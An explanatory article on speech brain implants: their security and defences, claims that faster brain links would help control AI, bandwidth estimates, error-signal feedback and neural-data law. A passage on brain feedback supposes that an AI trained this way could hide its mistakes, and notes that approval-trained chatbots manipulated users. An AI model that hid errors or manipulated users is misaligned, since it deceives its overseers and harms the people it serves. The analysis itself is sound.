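
### Has anyone attacked an implant user?

There is no publicly known attack on a person through a brain implant. Researchers have come closest in the laboratory, where Marin, Singelée and colleagues worked out the private wireless protocol of a widely used commercial brain stimulator (*Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, 2018). According to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018), they had the equipment doctors use to program the device, but believed an attacker without it could do the same more slowly. A successful attacker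 could change the voltage and disable or kill the patient.

The lack of known attacks on speech BCI users is weak evidence of safety, because so few people have these implants, criminals have little to gain from attacking them, and an attack might be mistaken for a malfunction. The record of deep brain stimulators is more reassuring, since well over 100,000 people have received one and there are no known attacks on these devices.

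In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues expect the average patient to face unskilled opportunists and prominent people to attract more targeted attacks. They think physical tampering is unlikely and worry more about software updates, weak logins, wireless links and the paired phone. They cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven existing devices encrypted its data, but several of those were research prototypes and one was an early Neuralink design, so the survey is a poor guide to implants in 2026. They also describe a hack that affects millions of people at once, but next-generation interfaces don't have that many users yet.

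Exposure to attack also depends on the implant's design. T15's electrodes connect to a computer by cable, so an attacker can't reach them by radio but could still attack the computer. Neuralink's implant is wireless, which is more convenient but also lets attackers target the wireless connection.

In the United States, a 2022 law requires companies that apply to sell such devices to show how they will handle security flaws and to list the software inside. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* reports that the FDA, in its 2025 guidance, also expects a secure design and a way to fix flaws throughout the device's life. But speech BCIs are still in trials, so their makers have not yet had to apply. The FDA and an ethics board review each trial, and *Mind the gap*, an article on the oversight of implant research, warns that most ethics boards have no cybersecurity expert. Headbands sold for sleep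 or relaxation generally do not go through medical-device review.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted link | Eavesdropping and changes in transit | Hidden speech, or malicious software on the phone or computer |
| Verified updates | Software that doesn't come from the manufacturer | A decoder the manufacturer trained on altered data |
| Speaker check | Television and most strangers | A good clone or a recording of the user |
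| Confirmation on a second channel | Most false commands | An attacker who controls both channels |
| Physical off switch | New recordings and commands | Theft of stored recordings |

Installing a **verified update** can still break the device. In 2017 the FDA approved new software for 465,000 Americans whose pacemakers had a security flaw. Each patient had to visit a clinic, and the FDA estimated that the update would completely disable about 0.003% of devices, or about 14. The flaw was not known to have harmed anyone. Schroder and colleagues therefore want implants to check each update during download, transfer and installation, and to return to the previous version if the update fails.

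**Speaker checks** can work without a stored voiceprint. Liu and colleagues built software that separates the voices in a recording and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be giving instructions. It cut the average success rate of ten kinds of attack from 49% to about 14%. Instructing the model to resist such attacks helped much less. But the software also blocked 14% of legitimate requests in cafeteria noise and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. They acknowledge that a recording or a good clone of the user's voice would make the software less effective.

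**A second channel**, such as a confirmation request on the user's phone, adds protection when the voice check fails. If users wrongly approved one in ten false requests, an attack that gets past the voice software 14% of the time would succeed only 1.4% of the time. But if the software asked for confirmation whenever it suspected a second speaker, people in meetings would have to confirm about a third of their own requests.

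The user, not the caller, must choose the second channel used to confirm a request. The Arup employee suspected that the first message was a scam, but the criminals' video call removed the doubt. The employee could have called the finance chief on a known number before paying. The second channel must also be technically separate from the first. T15 rates his decoded sentences with his eyes, which catches decoding errors, but the same computer handles both the decoding and the ratings, so malicious software on it could fake his approval.

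An off switch is a simpler defense for a smart speaker than for a speech BCI, because switching off the whole BCI has the same effect as an attack that blocks it. Schroder and colleagues recommend that patients be able to turn off the network connection, which would cut off remote attackers while the decoder kept working locally.

### Strict locks and emergencies

Strong authentication is hardest on the people who depend most on these devices. A paralysed user can't type a password or use a fingerprint reader. If she logs in through her decoder, a fault in the decoder could lock her out of the settings she needs to fix it. If her carer holds the login, the carer can read her recordings and change her settings. Schroder and colleagues want patients to always be able to block or reset any login. A speech BCI user could do this with an eye-operated switch.

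In an emergency, doctors may need to adjust a stimulator they have never seen, in a patient who can't give them a password. Marin and colleagues proposed giving access to any programmer that touches the patient's skin for a few seconds (quoted in Boing Boing, 2018). This stops an attacker across the street, and most patients would notice a stranger holding a device against them. But the method protects paralysed patients least, because they may not be able to push the device away or call for help.

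A better compromise is to give emergency staff only the access they need. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and for changing settings. Emergency access could be even narrower, allowing staff to stop the stimulation or return it to settings the patient's doctor has approved, but not to open recordings or install software. The device should sound an alert and log the event whenever someone uses emergency access. Returning to approved settings will often be safer than stopping, since some patients are severely disabled without stimulation.

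A speech BCI that only records poses less of a dilemma. Emergency doctors have little reason to change its settings, so its maker can lock out strangers completely. The more likely emergency is that the device stops working at night, when the user has no other quick way to speak. She should be able to restart it herself, or through someone she has chosen, without waiting for the company's server to approve the login.

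## Whether a faster link to AI would make people safer

BCI companies mostly aim to restore speech and movement. Some of their founders also claim that fast links between brains and computers would help protect humanity from AI. Elon Musk has argued this for Neuralink since 2017.

### Musk's argument

The argument is about *bandwidth*, the amount of information a channel carries each second. Engineers measure it in bits per second, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. In Dubai in February 2017, Elon Musk warned that computers can process a trillion bits a second and people only 10, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. He said a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping an AI that is cleverer than people under human control. In November 2018 he added a political aim, a "democratization of intelligence" so that nobody could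 monopolise it, as quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*.

Musk gave a fuller version in an interview in August 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said that an AI waiting for people to get their words out would find it "like talking to a tree" (also reported in Fortune, 2024), and compared the AI to somebody who wants to make a plant happy but learns very little from it. If people could send information much faster, he said, "we could better align collective human will with AI". He thought their output could rise by a factor of a thousand, or perhaps a million or more, but said he wouldn't call the idea "some panacea".

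The argument has three premises:

1. People send information to computers far more slowly than an AI could receive it.
2. The delay comes from their bodies, so a brain interface would remove it.
3. People with a faster link would be better able to keep AI doing what they want.

### Merge Labs and OpenAI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger of people and machines is "probably our best-case scenario". His idea of a merger was broad enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot.

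Altman also co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. In January 2026, the company announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, it wants to detect brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than today's electrodes, and to add proteins to neurons that make their activity easier to detect. Delivering the proteins would probably require a gene therapy, and no existing one could spread widely enough through the brain.

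Another co-founder, Alex Blania, calls such a device "equally important as AGI itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Blania began thinking about the device because he expected AGI, perhaps very soon, but he says the device will probably take many years. If he is right about both, the device will arrive too late to help people control the first AGI systems.

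OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by the usefulness of brain interfaces and does not claim that they would keep AI under control. OpenAI argues that technology improves whenever people gain a more direct way to express intent, and expects these interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals".

Interpretation of this kind can make an interface much easier to use, but it can't add information about what the person wants. Let M be what she means, S the recorded signal, C everything the AI already knows about her, and O the output it computes from S and C. Information theory then guarantees that

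I(M; O | C) ≤ I(M; S | C)

where I(M; O | C) is how much the output reveals about her meaning beyond what the AI already knew. If a faint signal becomes a fluent paragraph, the extra detail comes from the AI's expectations. That is fine for a routine email. It is a problem for Musk's third premise, because an AI that fills in most of a message learns little from it about what people want.

### How to count bits

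Musk's figure of 10 bits a second has respectable support. Zheng and Meister calculated the rate for many activities and kept getting about 10 (*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024; published in *Neuron*, 2025). An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second. At five letters a word and Shannon's estimate of about one bit a letter, that makes 10 bits a second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

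Other researchers get higher figures for speech. Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that all of them carry about 39 bits a second. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the information in each syllable, given the one before. By this measure, a language with 5 bits per syllable spoken at 8 syllables a second has the same rate as one with 8 bits per syllable spoken at 5 syllables a second.

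Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, instead used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the conversation so far, and got 13 bits a second for English. Listeners who follow a conversation can guess much of what comes next, so each word gives them less new information. The two figures therefore measure much the same activity but take different amounts of context into account.

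Cursor figures measure something else again. In a common test, the user selects squares on a grid, and the score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. The Davis group (Singer-Clark and colleagues, *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, 2025) reported 2.9 bits a second for T15, who moved the cursor with signals from the same implant that he uses to speak. On a grid of 36 squares, that would take about 34 correct selections a minute with no mistakes. At the same pace on a grid of 900 squares, the score would be 5.6, although smaller squares are harder to hit. Neuralink reported 8.0 for Noland Arbaugh in 2024, but the two scores are comparable only if the grids were alike.

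A third method, which the psychologist Paul Fitts introduced in the 1950s, scores each pointing movement by the target's distance and width. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) used this method and found 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse, and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, which needs no surgery.

| Activity | Bits a second | What the figure counts |
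|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 39 | Each syllable, given the one before |
| Conversation | 13 | Each word, given the conversation so far |
| Expert typing | 10 | Each letter, at one bit |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8 to 6.4 | Distance to the target and its width |
| T15's cursor | 2.9 | Choices among squares on a grid |

The table's rates for speech and T15's cursor come from different methods, so they don't show that speech is 13 times as fast. A fairer comparison counts one bit a letter throughout. By that measure, ordinary speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits a second, Neuralink's reported 75 words a minute about 6, and T15's average at home about 5. For anyone who can talk, a microphone is still at least twice as fast as the best speech implant.

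Musk also says that people average less than one bit a second over a whole day. This is about right. Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007 that people speak around 16,000 words a day. At one bit a letter, that is 0.9 bits a second. But the average includes sleep and the hours when people have nothing to say, so it doesn't measure a limit that a device could remove.

### Hand and mouth, or thought?

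For someone who can't move or speak, the body is plainly what limits communication, which is why T15's implant helped him so much. Musk's argument depends on the same being true of healthy people, and most of the evidence is against that.

Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second with little need for his hands. A champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits a second, and a champion at memorising binary digits about 5. These rates should be far higher than a typist's if slow hands were the main limit, and they are not. In The Transmitter's article *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number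 in brain science’*, Meister said that the fingers and larynx are "not a tight bottleneck".

The tests have a weakness, since memorising a cube is harder than having a thought. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies, so the brain could form plans faster than those estimates suggest. Nobody has shown that it does. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimate that the mental processes that select what to attend to have a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second.

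*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate thinking but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. They may well be right, and a robotic arm would move more smoothly if it could use the signals involved in that unconscious control. But telling an AI what one wants is deliberate, so their objection doesn't make the second premise true.

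Implant companies have a commercial reason to dispute the low figure, and Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* questions whether it captures everything a person does. More electrodes could help even if the figure is right. Jiang explains that a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover a slow message accurately, because the message is spread across many noisy neurons. More electrodes could therefore make T15's sentences more accurate and less tiring to produce without letting him think of them any faster.

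Healthy people might still gain something. Musk says he listens to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, or double if he is paying attention, so people can probably follow language faster than they usually speak it. That suggests room for a speedup of about two times, whereas Musk was hoping for at least a thousand.

### From speed to control

Suppose a brain interface let people send 10,000 bits a second instead of 10. An AI that communicates at a trillion bits a second would still be 100 million times faster. Even if the interface made people a million times faster than they are now, the AI would be 100,000 times faster than them. If people had to match an AI's speed to control it, no brain interface would be enough.

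People already control machines that work much faster than they do by setting goals and limits, checking results and switching the machines off. A stop command takes one bit. It has to arrive quickly and the machine has to obey it, but neither depends on bandwidth. Musk himself suggests that people's role alongside AI may be as a "source of will". If so, they need to convey what they want, which takes only about 100 bits for a 20-word goal.

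The plant comparison is harder to dismiss because a short goal leaves out a great deal. A woman who asks an agent to cut her company's costs may not mention that she would never lay off her oldest employee. With a faster link she could give more examples and corrections, and the agent would make fewer wrong guesses. But often she hasn't decided what she would accept, so there is no decision to decode. If the decoder picked up her passing impulses instead, the agent might act on wishes she would reject after a moment's thought. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as a person's message only once that person has recognised and approved it. As decoders improve, her approval therefore becomes the slowest step.

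Checking an AI's work depends even less on bandwidth. A 1,000-page bridge design produced by an AI would take about 21 hours to read at an ordinary speed. A device that let a mayor absorb it in two hours would not help her judge whether the bridge would stand, because she isn't an engineer. Nick Bostrom made the related point in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eyes already send the brain millions of bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of them.

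A fast link could also make people easier to influence. Musk says Neuralink's device generates electrical signals as well as reading them, and Merge Labs' scientists say ultrasound might alter brain activity as well as detect it. A system that could read its user's reactions in detail and act directly on her brain would be much better equipped than a voice assistant for closed-loop manipulation. Altman wrote in 2017 that he had "a very hard time resisting" the algorithms on his phone, even though they had no direct access to his brain. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (2024) also lists the standardisation of thought as a risk. If millions of people came to think with the help of the same AI, they would be less likely to notice its mistakes.

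Designers could avoid direct influence by building implants that only record. This would give up half of the merger, since people would still take in the AI's answers through their eyes and ears. It would also leave open who controls the AI, and connecting someone to a company's AI doesn't make the company's interests the same as hers.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* defends merging with machines on broader grounds. It argues that strict limits on AI would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that without a closer fusion with machines people will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world". The risk of losing that grasp is a reason to want better ways of understanding AI. Software that explains or tests an AI's work could provide some of them through an ordinary screen, without the wait for a safe implant.

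### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Experiments support a more modest proposal, which is to use brain signals to tell a machine when it has made a mistake, rather than to help people communicate faster. When someone sees an error, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp changes within about half a second, a response called an *error-related potential*. Detecting it requires no surgery, and the person doesn't have to press a button or say anything.

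In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used the brain's error signals to train machines. Twelve people wearing EEG caps watched a device, in one case a real robotic arm, try to reach a target. The software treated each error signal as a penalty and gradually learned which movements led to the target, so the participants never had to steer. The method suits people who can't move, because judging a movement is much easier than controlling every part of it.

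In 2018 a group at MIT (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues) let people supervise a robot that was choosing among drilling targets. Supervision raised the robot's rate of correct choices from about 70% to more than 97%. The EEG only signalled that something was wrong, and the person then pointed the robot to the right target with a hand gesture that muscle sensors detected. Much of the gain therefore came from a deliberate correction.

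These signals carry little information. If software classifies them correctly 80% of the time, and right and wrong actions are equally common, each signal supplies about 0.28 bits. A button press that is right 99% of the time supplies about 0.92 bits. Brain feedback is useful because it takes so little effort. Someone supervising a dozen robots could not press a button for every movement, but she might watch them all and let the software slow down any robot that seemed to surprise her.

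The method has a more serious limit as a way to align advanced AI, because the brain doesn't respond to errors the person misses. It may also respond to a correct action she didn't expect. An AI trained this way would learn to avoid visible mistakes, and it could do so by hiding them, much as chatbots trained on users' approval learned to manipulate some of those users. Her involuntary reactions would be harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but the AI would still be learning from what she believed about its work.

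In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues propose a different use of brain recordings. They suggest training AI systems on neural data so that the systems represent the world more as people do, and studying the brain to find out what goals its learning serves. Some early evidence supports the first idea. Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to match recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. The networks' mistakes became more like human ones, and deliberately altered images fooled them less often. Nobody has shown that the method extends from recognising objects to sharing human values, which is a much larger step. But it needs detailed recordings from only a few animals or volunteers, so it could work even if nobody else ever connected their brain to an AI.

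## What the law protects

Volunteers whose brain recordings help train an AI have some legal rights over those recordings, but these rights vary with where the volunteers live, what kind of sensor made the recording and who holds it. Legislators have tried to protect the recordings, shield people from conclusions that others draw from the recordings, preserve people's freedom to choose, and ensure that devices are safe. For a sleep headband, one rule might require the maker to ask before recording, while another might stop the wearer's employer from using the data to infer her mood. Other rules might ban secret stimulation while she sleeps or require the maker to prove that the headband won't burn her scalp.

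### Recordings: four American definitions

Four US states now have privacy laws that name neural data, and each defines it differently:

| State, in force since | What counts | What the definition leaves out | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves that a device can process | Possibly anything not used to identify the person | Get consent first |
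| California, January 2025 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Anything inferred from "nonneural information" | Limit its use of the data if the person asks |
| Montana, October 2025 | The same measurements, plus data associated with neural activity | "Downstream physical effects" such as breathing rate | Get express consent, and ask again before selling the data or using it for marketing |
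| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | All other nerves | Get consent first |

Colorado's definition is the hardest to apply. In the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), neural data is a type of biological data, which the act limits to data that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, concludes that the act may cover very little, because companies rarely use brain recordings to identify people. But the act also states without qualification that biological data "includes neural data". Its opening declaration lists the two as separate additions to the state's sensitive data and applies the identification condition only to biological data. On that reading, all neural data is sensitive. A company that sells brain-recording headbands can't be sure which reading a court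 would choose.

California's legislators worried more about defining neural data too broadly. Every human action starts in the nervous system, so too broad a definition would turn any record of behaviour into neural data. Trade associations complained that even mouse movements might count. According to the official bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024), the exclusion for nonneural information solves this problem. Brain scans that measure blood flow still count, but pupil dilation, breathing rate and "motor activity" do not.

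It is unclear which side of that line a muscle-sensing wristband falls on. It measures electrical activity in muscles, which sounds like motor activity, but the same analysis mentions Facebook's purchase of a wristband start-up as an example of the technology that prompted the bill. The trade associations also argued that nerves outside the brain and spinal cord can't reveal anyone's thoughts. That is a good argument about inner speech, which muscle sensors barely register, but a wristband can still identify its wearer or detect a tremor.

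California lets a consumer tell a company to use her sensitive data only for what the service needs, but it doesn't require the company to get her consent first. Victory notes that the right to limit use applies only when the company uses the data to infer things about her.

Montana's law looks the strictest. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), a company must get separate consent before it passes neural data to another company or uses it for a new purpose, and it can't give the data to an insurer or employer without express consent. But the legislature added these rules to an older law on genetic privacy and didn't change that law's definition of a covered "entity", which covers businesses that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A headband maker that does neither may therefore have no duties under the law. Victory suspects this gap was an accident.

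The parts of Montana's law that bind the government don't depend on that definition. State agencies may collect neural data only under a specific state law, a search warrant or an investigative subpoena. This protects a suspect whose brain recordings the police want, though a court can still authorise the search.

Connecticut's definition is narrower because it excludes the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but its consent rule has fewer gaps. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through a manipulative screen design. Most people accept privacy policies without reading them, so this rule excludes the most common kind of agreement.

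In 2026, legislators in other states proposed definitions with similar weaknesses. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an Illinois bill excludes motor activity, as Montana's law does, and that New York bills exclude nonneural information without defining it. A Virginia bill would classify neural data as biometric data, which could create the same problem as in Colorado because Virginia's existing definition of biometric data depends on identifying a person.

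### Voiceprints, health records and federal law

American privacy law protects a voice mainly as a means of identification. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000. The act doesn't cover a recording until someone extracts a voiceprint from it. Connecticut's law similarly excludes audio recordings from biometric data unless a company uses them to generate data that identifies someone. A company that analyses a caller's mood without identifying her falls outside both rules.

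State health-data laws can also cover what a company infers about a person's health. Connecticut defines consumer health data as any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental condition, so a voice recording becomes health data once the company searches it for signs of depression. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. Colorado's privacy regulations generally require consent for inferences that reveal a mental or physical health condition. These rules depend on what the company is trying to learn, so they apply to both microphones and brain-sensing headbands. They probably don't cover ordinary sadness or boredom, because those aren't health conditions.

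The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects records held by hospitals, insurers and the contractors who work for them. The hospital that implants a BCI has to follow HIPAA, but the company that made the device may not have to if it receives recordings directly from the user. Colorado's legislators were therefore only partly right when they wrote that medical neurotechnologies already come under health privacy laws.

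Congress has passed no general privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and that it can't directly regulate medical devices. Grande (2025) reported in *Senate Dems Float Bill To Shield Neural Data From Misuse* that three Democratic senators proposed a federal framework for brain activity data in September 2025. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

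### The European approach to recordings

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data. It doesn't mention neural data, but a voice recording and an EEG linked to a person both qualify, and a company needs a legal ground to use either. A stricter rule applies to special categories of data, including health, political opinions, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. A company needs explicit consent to use these unless an exception applies, such as one for medical care or research.

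In August 2022 the EU's highest court interpreted this list broadly. A Lithuanian rule required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his partner's name for publication online. The court held that the name was sensitive data because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, and regardless of the sensor used, a voice recording that a company analyses for depression is health data, and an implant recording decoded into "I'm voting for the Greens" reveals a political opinion.

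The GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include mood, attention or tiredness, and lawyers dispute whether a raw recording is sensitive because someone could later extract a diagnosis from it. A company that doesn't try to extract one can often treat a voice recording as ordinary personal data. It would need a legal ground other than consent for an accidental recording, because the GDPR requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act, and a false activation involves none.

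### Limits on inferring emotion

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on workplace surveillance. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers public and private employers, and carries a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

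The ban on emotion inference applies whatever the source, so it should cover software that guesses an employee's mood from her voice, face or emails. Under the ban on neural data, an employer who used a headband to record an employee's brain activity would break the rule whatever the employer wanted to learn, even if the employer never looked at the results.

One sentence could weaken both bans. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool doesn't do the forbidden things. If that condition covers only the words "or otherwise", a haulage company can make drivers wear EEG caps to detect drowsiness, but if it covers the whole sentence, the company can't. Work on aircraft, defence and space products is also exempt if federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary.

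The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in schools since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the voice, the face and the way a person types. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails, although California's does. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so a haulage company could monitor its drivers for drowsiness, subject to the GDPR.

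The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition protects workers and pupils but not customers. In the Commission's example, a call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking callers'. Since August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition on customers has had to tell them.

Emotion recognition outside work and school also counts as high-risk AI, so it is subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The negotiators did not change the start date of the emotion ban.

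### Protecting a person's choices

The AI Act also bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

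According to the Act's preamble, machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over what a person perceives. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game played through a brain-sensing headset, which could break the ban if it secretly trained the player's brain to give away her bank details. The guidelines also state that the ban doesn't target brain interfaces in general.

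The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that people would call manipulative. An assistant that waits until its owner is tired and then sells her a £10 subscription probably doesn't break the rule, though one that repeatedly steered somebody in debt towards expensive loans might. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list tiredness or loneliness. It could protect a paralysed person whose implant company took advantage of her dependence on the device, but it also requires significant harm.

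Disclosure duties require less proof. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic speech, though the May agreement gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do so. The marking rule exempts software that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the meaning of the user's input. A speech BCI that reads out its user's own words in a synthetic voice might be exempt, but a chatbot that drafts her reply probably wouldn't be.

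A bill introduced in the US state of Vermont tried to protect choice against direct interference with the brain. According to LegiPlex's *H.366*, the bill defines "consciousness bypass" as using neurotechnology to manipulate a person's brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli without her awareness. This definition is already too narrow because it leaves out ultrasound, which Merge Labs hopes to use. It also doesn't cover a voice interface that sounds hurt when a customer tries to cancel.

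### The safety of the device

Medical-device laws protect the user's body. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant in people, and must show that the implant is reasonably safe and effective before selling it. These rules rarely apply to relaxation headbands, but the EU goes further with headsets that stimulate the brain. It considers them risky even without a medical purpose, so it regulates them under its medical-device law and puts them in the highest risk class. That law does not cover EEG headsets that only record and are sold without medical claims.

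An implant could meet every safety standard and still send its maker a log of the user's private thoughts, because the regulator's evidence would concern infection, electrode failure and whether the decoder works. Cybersecurity rules help protect privacy by making recordings harder to steal, but they don't limit what the manufacturer does with recordings it collected lawfully.

### Chile's ruling and UNESCO's recommendation

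In October 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and directs legislators to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, tested it in court. He had bought an Insight, a consumer EEG headset made by the American company Emotiv, and used it with a free account. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers and let him access them only if he paid for a licence. He sued, arguing that the company was putting his brain data at risk of theft, sale and reuse. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details before using the data for research.

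A lower court rejected Girardi's claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him on 9 August 2023. It held that a company needs specific consent to use a customer's brain data for research, even if it has removed the customer's name. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

The case shows that a court can protect brain recordings without a detailed statute, because the judges relied on the constitution, existing privacy law and international principles. But under Chile's Civil Code a judgment binds only the parties to the case. Emotiv had to delete Girardi's data, while other customers would have to sue or persuade a regulator to act. Judges in other countries can cite the ruling but don't have to follow it.

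In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children and warns against monitoring employees' productivity through their brain activity. It also covers other data that can reveal mental states, while most American laws on neural data focus on nerve signals. The recommendation isn't binding. Member states have to submit it to the appropriate national authorities, normally within a year, but they don't have to pass any law, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

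### Four cases

| Case | "Neural data" in the four US states? | Other US protection | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wristband that reads muscle signals | Colorado: yes, but perhaps protected only if it identifies her. California: unclear. Montana: probably not. Connecticut: no | The FTC, if the company misleads her | Personal data, with stricter rules if the company uses it to identify her or detect illness |
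| A consumer EEG headset | Yes in all four, though the doubts about Colorado's and Montana's laws remain | The FTC, and AB 1883 if an employer collects the data | Personal data, with stricter rules for health or identification |
| Mood that a voice assistant infers | No | Some state health-data laws if the company looks for a mental illness; AB 1883 at work | Banned at work and in schools; elsewhere the company must tell her |
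| Inner speech that an implant decodes in a trial | It fits the definitions, but exemptions for medical research usually apply | Federal rules on trial consent and device safety; HIPAA for the hospital's records | Health data, so the researchers need explicit consent or a specific exception |

Suppose a company wants to know whether a woman in Connecticut is feeling low this evening, but not whether she is ill. It needs her consent to use her EEG headset, because the recording measures her brain. It can probably use her voice without asking, although a minute of speech usually reveals more about her than a minute of EEG. It could also use a smartwatch that tracks her pulse. Her legal protection would depend on the sensor, even though the company would reach the same conclusion each time.

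The definitions can also protect data that reveals very little. When T15 moves a cursor with his implant, the recording that produces "left, left, click" is neural data, but a record of his visitor making the same movements with a mouse is ordinary data. The raw brain recording deserves extra care because it may contain more than the movement, but his sequence of clicks reveals no more than the visitor's.

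Surprisingly, the implant user, whose inner speech is most exposed, gets little from the new state laws because she is in a trial. Trial rules require informed consent and independent review, but Montana's law waives the rights to see data, delete it and revoke consent for people who agree in writing to take part in clinical research, as long as the data is used only for that research. The FDA also expects companies to keep data recorded before a participant withdrew, since deleting it could hide a safety problem. That is a good reason to keep records of infections and device failures, but a weaker one for keeping hours of raw signal.

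### Should the law single out neural data?

The best argument for special laws starts from the fact that a wearer cannot control what her brain signals reveal, which Colorado's legislators call involuntary disclosure. A rule that applies when the signals are collected works even if nobody yet knows what the recording will reveal, whereas a rule about inferences applies only when somebody draws one, which may be years later, after the company has sold the recording.

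Special laws are also easier to enforce and to pass. An inspector can examine a headband's hardware to find out whether it measures brain activity, whereas an inference happens inside a company's software, where customers can't see it. Neural data bills have met little resistance in legislatures. California's passed the state Senate by 38 votes to 0, and *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) records votes of 33 to 2 and 127 to 15 in Connecticut. But when California's legislature passed a broad ban on the sale and sharing of sensitive data, Governor Newsom vetoed it as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

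Victory argues the opposite. A company can infer someone's emotions from their heart rate, breathing, sweating and speech, perhaps more accurately than from their brain. If a law protects only brain recordings, the company can learn the same thing from an unregulated sensor. Victory also argues that such laws encourage people to think that brain-recording devices can read minds, which could divert attention from the microphones that most people already own.

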